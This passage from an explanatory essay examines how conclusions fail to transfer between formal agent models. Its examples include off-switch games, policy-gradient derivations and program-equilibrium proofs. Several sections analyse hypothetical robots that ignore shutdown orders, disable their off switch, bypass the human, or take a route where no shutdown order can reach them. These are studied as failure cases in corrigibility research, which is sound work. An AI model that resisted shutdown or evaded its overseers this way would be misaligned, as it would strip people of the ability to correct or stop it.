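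*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a robot ignore human orders. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects either 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

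In half of those cases the result is −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative however well the human plays. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that ignoring the order is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is still true, but it requires the robot to draw correct conclusions from its evidence, and this robot doesn't.

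Carey also considers a robot with obedience to shutdown orders hard-coded. The human can then order the safe action and, if the robot ignores that, order it to shut down. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot finds a route to its goal on which nobody can give the shutdown order, it takes that route, and the expected value is negative again. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down isn't reliable either, since it will still avoid the switch if the detour benefits it even slightly.

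People need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed. Carey therefore argues that the button should depend on as little as possible, such as one small verified module, rather than on the whole prior being right.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which shares three of the off-switch paper's four authors, examines what happens when a robot's model is wrong. Its robots infer from a person's orders how much the person cares about various features of an outcome. Suppose a passenger orders a car to take the coast road for the view, but the car's model includes only time and fuel. If the coast road is worse on both, no weighting of the two makes it the best choice, so the car treats the order as a mistake.

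In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore err on the side of including too many.

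Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model would have led it to follow each of them. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. The test helped robots with missing features without harming the others. Carey objects that a system protected against some errors in its model will still resist correction when the model has other errors.

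### When the robot and the human see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the perfectly rational human and the shared goal. In its simplest example, a robot has code that deletes files from the human's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

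| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code the robot has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. Always waiting therefore earns an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 over the four cases.

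The human and robot do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies gives as high an average. The human is therefore better off on average when the robot sometimes bypasses them, even though they are rational. Garber and colleagues still consider this a possible concern, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything the person wants.

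The robot can provably always wait without loss if the human's observations contain all the relevant information in the robot's. If the robot's observations contain everything relevant in the human's, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, the robot does not always defer more to a better-informed human.

In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always waits if the human can see only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, the robot runs one type of code immediately and waits only with the other, which raises the average to 4/3. The worst case, a loss of 5, occurs when the second type of code runs on version 1.0. A human who sees the full number can block exactly that case, provided they can tell from the robot's waiting which code it has. Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less.

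Communication can restore deference. In the first example, if the robot could tell the human which code it had, the human would approve only the cases worth +3 and +5, so always waiting would earn 8/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that waiting is always optimal if the robot can report everything it has observed. This is not guaranteed if the robot can send only a limited number of messages. For any such limit, there is a game in which allowing one more message changes the robot from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. If the human can report everything to the robot, the robot can decide alone.

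These results describe the best possible pair of policies, which real learning algorithms may not find. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

### More rounds and costly questions

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave let the game continue for 100 rounds. The robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1, and doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to shut down. It would comply in a one-round game, but here it has 99 rounds left in which to propose the other action, so it stays on. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human also answer "wait". If the human could have said "wait" but still orders a shutdown, a robot that trusts the human's judgment gains nothing by staying on.

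Longer games also involve longer plans, which people judge less reliably. The robot could propose one small step at a time, but it would then have to ask far more often, and each question takes up the human's time. For the robot that was 99% confident in its plan, asking a perfect human raises the expected payoff from 9.7 to 9.9, so it will skip the question if the time lost by asking lowers the payoff by more than 0.2.

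Freedman and Gleave don't think every loss of deference is dangerous. An assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. In their examples, robots that failed to defer typically paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and warn against assuming that formal results about it will transfer to real systems.

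### Learning without asking

A robot may also be able to learn what people want without leaving them in control. In the first example, it could disable the switch, study the human until it knows U, and then act only if the plan is good. If it is sure to learn U, this yields 6, the same as waiting for a human who never errs. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting yields only 4.6, so the robot prefers to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified this possibility as an important limitation of their model.

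*Problem of fully updated deference* develops a general objection to the off-switch guarantee. Once the robot has learned all it can about its goal, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now. The objection matters most if learning leads the robot to the wrong goal.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips, but unsure of the colour. The robot could let people switch it off and trust them to use the right colour, but it does better by its own standards if it learns the colour and then makes the paperclips whether or not anyone objects.

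In an exchange published with the example, Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, replied that the robot could be so certain only if its prior gave zero probability to every other goal. A robot with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. He added that if a robot's final goal was slightly wrong and it gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, it would probably still do far better than people on their own.

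Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to end up far from human values. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce a machine that was safe to leave running but would not let people change its goals.

They disagree mainly about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's sign-error example shows that this is possible, but not how likely a careful design is to fail that way. Yudkowsky offers no proof in the exchange for his prediction about all known learning rules.

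Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even an agent that values learning may fail to learn people's actual preferences, and that some agents might not value learning. The off-switch theorem relies on the result that free information never lowers expected utility, so it may not cover agents that don't maximize expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the off-switch result as conditional on calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human and no other source for the same information.

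### Deference by design

Some recent work tries more directly to ensure that robots obey shutdown orders. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot a small set of utilities designed for this purpose and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, studies whether agents that accept correction on their own still do so as a group.

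Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot must model its uncertainty about human preferences if it is to stay under the supervision of a fallible human. They keep this uncertainty for ordinary tasks, but for shutdown they add a strict ranking under which no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying a human who says "shut down". With ordinary numerical utilities, a large enough reward for finishing the task could always make up for disobeying, so they drop the assumption that every gain can be traded against every other. The robot's preference about shutdown also has to depend on what the human has just said, which they acknowledge is hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

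## Which checks catch these errors?

Transfer errors can go uncorrected for years. Sixteen years after Omohundro's 2007 argument about expected utility, Thornley objected that it overlooks completeness. Foster and colleagues corrected the usual lesson about behaviour cloning 14 years after Ross and Bagnell published their bound. Neither correction needed new data, because the failed step was already in the old argument. Before repeating a conclusion about a new agent model, anyone can try eight checks, most of which need only pencil and paper.

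### Reading the theorem

The first check is to write out the theorem in full, with every assumption and with "for every" and "there is" in the right order. For strictly proper scoring rules, the theorem is that for every probability q, the report p = q has the lowest expected loss. Because q comes first, it doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. In the flour example, q was 0.2 + 0.4p, which does depend on the report, so the theorem doesn't apply. Someone who remembers only that "proper scoring rules reward honesty" can't check this, because that summary leaves out the assumption that q is fixed.

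The next check is to find the step of the proof that uses each assumption. Solomonoff's error bound relies on each mistake removing at least half of the predictor's remaining probability. That step works only if the predictor sees the true next item whatever it predicted. AIXI never sees what happens after pressing the button it avoids, so the step fails for AIXI. This check can also show that a failed assumption is harmless or easy to replace, as Cifuentes found when he extended the world-model theorem to agents that can't see the whole state.

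A third check is whether the quantities are of the same kind. Physicists check this with units, which also works for rewards. Reward comes in points per step, while value, which adds up rewards over many steps, comes in points. The designer who trapped an agent on the stepping stone had in effect used (1 − β)r + βV, which adds points per step to points. Because each step has length 1, the numbers look compatible, and a computer will add them without raising an error. People can make a similar mistake with the power-seeking theorems. The theorems give a share of reward functions, but people want the probability that a trained system will behave in some way, and the two are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1.

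The easiest check is to reread the scope stated in the source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated the limits of their off-switch game, and Taylor did the same for quantilizers. It helps to read the latest version, because Turner narrowed the scope of his essay on reward more than a year after publishing it. Rereading won't help if the stated scope is wrong.

### The smallest example

A small example can show that a conclusion is false, while reading the proof can show only that it lacks support. The method is to build the new model with as few states and steps as possible, violate one assumption, keep everything else the same, and calculate whether the conclusion still holds.

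The quantilizer example used three risky acts, but it also works with two. The one-choice guarantee would then allow a disaster at most 10% of the time, but an agent that quantilizes at each step would still cause a disaster every time.

Changing one assumption at a time makes it possible to tell which change caused the error. It also helps to try a case where the assumption barely fails, since the error may then be small enough to accept. But an example can refute only a claim that something always holds. The button example shows that AIXI can get stuck, but not how often an agent with a sensible prior would.

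### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers, including himself, for using "wishful mnemonics", which name parts of a program after the abilities they hope to create. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead himself and many others. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince himself that it did some part of understanding. A name that describes what the code does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, would also work.

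Turner applies this to alignment in *Dreams of AI Alignment*. His list of suspect words includes "reward", "optimal", "utility", "agent", "power-seeking" and "discount rate". He had used "power-seeking" in the titles of his own theorems. In training, the discount rate is a multiplier that a developer applies to later learning signals, but the name makes it easy to assume that the trained system will care less about the future by the same factor.

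The check replaces a claim such as "training teaches the network to maximize reward" with a description of the mechanism. A program adjusts the network's parameters, and the size of each adjustment depends on a number, R. It no longer seems to follow that the network wants R. The check shows that a step is missing, but someone may still have a good argument that supplies it. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on the word "reward", because it explains how the adjustments could come to favour a policy that predicts R and acts to raise it.

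One commenter agreed that many terms are suggestive and that people need to think through the training process, but thought Turner's stronger claims went well beyond this. The commenter also thought the terms do little harm to people who have worked with them technically for long enough. That may be true of many readers, but even specialists can make mistakes about an equation they use every day.

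### A factor missing from eight algorithms

The policy gradient theorem says how to change a policy's parameters θ so as to raise its expected discounted return J as steeply as possible:

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Here Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected discounted return from step t onward under the current policy. The discount factor γ therefore appears both inside Q, where it discounts rewards after step t, and in the outer γᵗ, which discounts step t itself because it is t steps from the start.

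Most practical algorithms leave out the outer factor. There is a case for this, since at γ = 0.99 the correct formula gives step 500 a weight of only 0.7%, and the agent would learn very little about late situations. But Philip Thomas showed in 2014 that the shortened formula is not the gradient of the discounted return, so it is a mistake to keep calling it that. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that it need not be the gradient of any function.

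Their counterexample has two states. In the first, the agent can stop or go on to the second. In the second, it can stop for nothing or go on for a reward of 1, and either choice ends the episode. Let x and y be the probabilities of going on in the first and second states. (Nota and Thomas use other parameters, but the calculation is simplest with these.) The discounted return is γxy, so its slopes are

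γy in the x direction and γx in the y direction.

The shortened formula gives γy and x instead. If these were the slopes of a surface, the x-slope would change with y at the same rate as the y-slope changes with x. Both rates are γ for the true slopes, but they are γ and 1 for the shortened formula, so it fails this check whenever γ is below 1.

We can check the shortened slopes by adding up the gains they imply around the square of possible policies. If we start at x = 0, y = 0, then raise x to 1, raise y to 1, lower x to 0 and lower y to 0, the gains along the four sides are 0, 1, −γ and 0. The total should be 0 because we end where we started, but at γ = 0.9 it is 0.1. So no function can have those slopes, just as no utility function fits the customer with circular tastes in pizza.

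Nota and Thomas's other example shows that training can end in the worst possible policy. The agent chooses A or B at each of two steps, and a single parameter sets the probability of A at both.

| | First step | Second step | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | +100 |
| B | −1 | +2 | −100 |

The final payoff depends on the second choice. Always choosing A is best both over the whole episode, with 99 against −99, and for a myopic agent that counts only the first reward. When γ = 0, the correct formula gives the second step no weight, so training makes A more likely. The shortened formula weighs both steps equally. A is ahead by 2 at the first step and behind by 4 at the second, so every update makes A less likely, and the policy approaches always choosing B. Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

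Nota and Thomas then reviewed the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in the popular software library stable-baselines. All eight leave out the outer factor, and only one of the papers mentions this. Two papers, on A3C (2016) and ACKTR (2017), give false formulas for the gradient. A third, on SAC (2018), overstates what Thomas had shown about average reward, and Nota and Thomas consider three more misleading. The papers had hundreds or thousands of citations, and all but one appeared at leading conferences. Every false statement came after Thomas's correction. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) still describes the confusion as frequent and treats the shortened formula as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

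The mistake probably lasted because the algorithms work. Nota and Thomas call why they work an open question. Their theorem covers the plain update with exact values of Q, and they warn that it doesn't automatically apply to complete algorithms such as PPO, which change the update in other ways. In October 2026 they corrected parts of their paper, including some mathematical statements, but the main result and the original counterexamples stand.

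### A transfer proof from start to finish

Sometimes someone proves that a conclusion does carry over. One example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied programs that play it after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise.

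Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C. Let C be "both FairBots cooperate". If C is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove C, and both programs cooperate.

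No computer can run this FairBot, because it would have to rule out infinitely many proofs before defecting. A practical version, FairBot(k), stops after searching every proof of up to k symbols. Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee that two of these cooperate, because it is about provability with no limit on length. Its proof uses the fact that whenever C has a proof, there is also a proof that C has a proof. The second proof can be longer than the first and may not fit within k symbols. With a very small k, both programs find no proof and defect.

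Andrew Critch repaired the argument in 2016 with a "parametric bounded" version of Löb's theorem, which accounts for proof length. The theorem covers a claim C(k) for each number k, with a proof-length limit f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k. If the system can prove, for every sufficiently large k, that C(k) is true whenever C(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then it can prove C(k) for every k above some threshold. One general proof covers all these cases, and applying it to a particular k adds roughly as many symbols as k has digits. For large k, the resulting proof therefore fits within FairBot(k)'s limit, and two copies cooperate.

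The new conclusion holds only if k is large enough, a condition the old one lacked. It still assumes that the programs read each other's code and trust a sound proof system. Searching every proof up to length k also takes time that grows exponentially with k. Critch's theorem therefore covers programs with limited resources that act on proofs. Extending it to two language models that merely read each other's prompts would take another argument.

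### When several models agree

When nobody has proved that a conclusion transfers, a weaker check is to see whether it holds in many different models. The population biologist Richard Levins defended this approach in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In 2006, the philosopher Michael Weisberg turned it into a procedure known as robustness analysis. Researchers collect models that share a result, identify their common structure, state that this structure produces the result, and test how far the models can change before the result disappears.

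A standard example is the Volterra principle, that a pesticide which kills predators and prey alike raises the proportion of prey. In the simplest model the populations balance at

prey = m/(ab) and predators = r/a,

where r is the prey's growth rate, m the predators' death rate, a the rate of capture and b the efficiency with which predators turn food into offspring. With r = 1, m = 0.5 and a = b = 0.1, there are 50 prey and 10 predators. A pesticide that lowers r by 0.2 and raises m by 0.2 leaves 70 prey and 8 predators. If the model also limits how many prey the land can support, the pesticide still raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators. The shared structure is that each population's balance depends on the other's rate of growth or death.

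Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models can give the same result because they share a false assumption. Several coherence theorems, for example, support expected utility, but they all assume complete preferences. Another theorem with the same assumption would add no support to the conclusion for agents whose preferences have gaps. It makes sense to vary the doubtful assumption first, as Thornley did.

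Nancy Cartwright has broader doubts, mainly about economics. Economists have few general principles, so they have to add many details about their imaginary economies to derive anything. The result may depend on any of those details, and varying a few of them doesn't show that it is independent of the rest. The same objection applies to agent models with three states and two actions. Weisberg's procedure partly answers it, because it ends with a conditional statement about a structure that researchers can then look for in the real system. Redner did something similar when he checked the citation model's assumption against a million real citations.

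When people can't agree on what an agent wants, it also helps to study what happens across a whole class of utility functions, or to compare a few plausible ones, as Jessica recommends in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*. The power-seeking theorems take the first approach. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, so agreement among most reward functions is less informative than it would otherwise be.

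### Running the experiment

An experiment can test the conclusion in the system people care about. Researchers should state in advance what result would count against the conclusion, as Turner did when he set a 70% threshold for reward optimization. A good experiment also varies the suspect assumption directly, as Sinha and colleagues did when they planted errors in language models' earlier answers.

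Experiments can miss an error whose effects are rare, still in the future, or not visibly harmful. The missing discount factor, for example, went unnoticed in algorithms that performed well. Results from a toy environment may also fail to carry over to the real system if the two differ in the assumption that matters.

### Which check exposes which error?

In the table, "gap" means a check shows that the argument no longer supports the conclusion, "false" means it produces a case where the conclusion fails, and "repair" means it leads to a narrower or modified result that holds. "Value as reward" refers to the stepping-stone trap, and "growing errors" refers to the claim that a language model's errors must compound exponentially. The estimates of how much effort each check takes are rough.

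| Check | Scoring rules | AIXI | Value as reward | Quantilizers | Reward as goal | Growing errors | Off switch | Policy gradient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List assumptions | gap | gap | gap | gap | – | gap | gap | – | Under an hour |
| Find the proof step | gap | gap | gap | gap | – | gap | gap | gap | Hours, some mathematics |
| Compare kinds | – | – | gap | – | gap | – | – | – | Minutes |
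| Smallest example | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | Hours |
| Neutral names | – | – | gap | – | gap | – | – | – | Minutes |
| Transfer proof | repair | repair | repair | repair | – | – | repair | repair | Weeks to years |
| Experiment | – | – | false | – | – | false | false | – | Days to months, computing |
| Stated scope | gap | gap | – | gap | – | – | gap | gap | Minutes |

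The table makes small examples look better at catching errors than they are. People who discover an error usually look for a small example to explain it, so errors that are hard to illustrate this way are less likely to become well known. The right example is also much easier to choose once someone has said what is wrong. "Reward as goal" has few marks because its conclusion came from a way of speaking, so there is no proof to examine. Comparing kinds and changing names are the easiest ways to see the gap in that case.

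### What a proof assistant can and can't check

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal derivation. It helps list assumptions because it rejects any proof that uses an unstated one. For example, someone trying to derive expected utility in Lean from the avoidance of losses alone would get stuck at the step that requires completeness.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem fits the system that someone applies it to. A company could define its recommender system as a bandit, prove that choosing the highest immediate reward is always best, and then release the system to users whose tastes change with what they watch. Every line of the proof would be correct, but calling the system a bandit would be an error, and finding it would require comparing the definition with how the users behave. Lean also accepts the same proof whether a definition is called "corrigible"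 or G0034, so a wishful mnemonic can still mislead readers of a formal proof.

### How well do people and AI models judge research?

AI models could apply these checks to far more papers than people have time for, if their judgment is good enough. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a related kind of judgment in *TASTE*. They had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then kept 92 pairs in which the same researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in both scores. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

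The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The rest scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, luck can move a score by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

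Researchers often disagreed too. They agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussing them and 49% across all ratings afterwards, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose only where researchers were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Rereading can fix the 17% of disagreements in which one researcher had misread the proposal, but not the 23% that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers, with only about ten minutes per proposal, nor the models, without web search, had enough to form a considered opinion.

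Preferring one proposal to another is also a different skill from finding a false step. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes benchmarks that come closer to testing the latter. One has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve accurate predictions of a model's behaviour or near-copies of it, and Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. Another compares models' ratings of arguments with experts' ratings, and even the best models score well below the estimated ceiling. Models therefore seem better at working out what follows in a given decision problem than at judging whether an argument is good. Catching transfer errors depends more on judging arguments, because the original derivation is usually correct. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifically tests judgements of soundness, using 1,099 machine-learning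 proposals and the scores that reviewers gave the original papers.

AI models do better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended research tasks while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing, though the uncertainty is wide. AI may therefore reduce the effort of running experiments faster than it reduces the effort of careful reading.

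### Has anyone tested the checks?

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of whether any of these checks helps people catch transfer errors. The evidence consists of cases like those in the table, where someone used a check and found an error. These cases don't show how often people used the same check and missed one.

Peer reviewers may miss many of these errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent papers containing nine deliberate major errors to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found about three on average, and short training courses made little difference. The errors were mostly in study design and reporting, so reviewers using a checklist for theorems might find a larger or smaller share.

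A similar test would be easy to set up for agent models. Researchers could write short applications of sound theorems, break a needed assumption in half of the applications, and give them to readers with and without a list of checks. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as errors found. Every idealized model differs from the system it stands for, so a reader could object to every application and catch all the planted errors without distinguishing the sound applications from the flawed ones.
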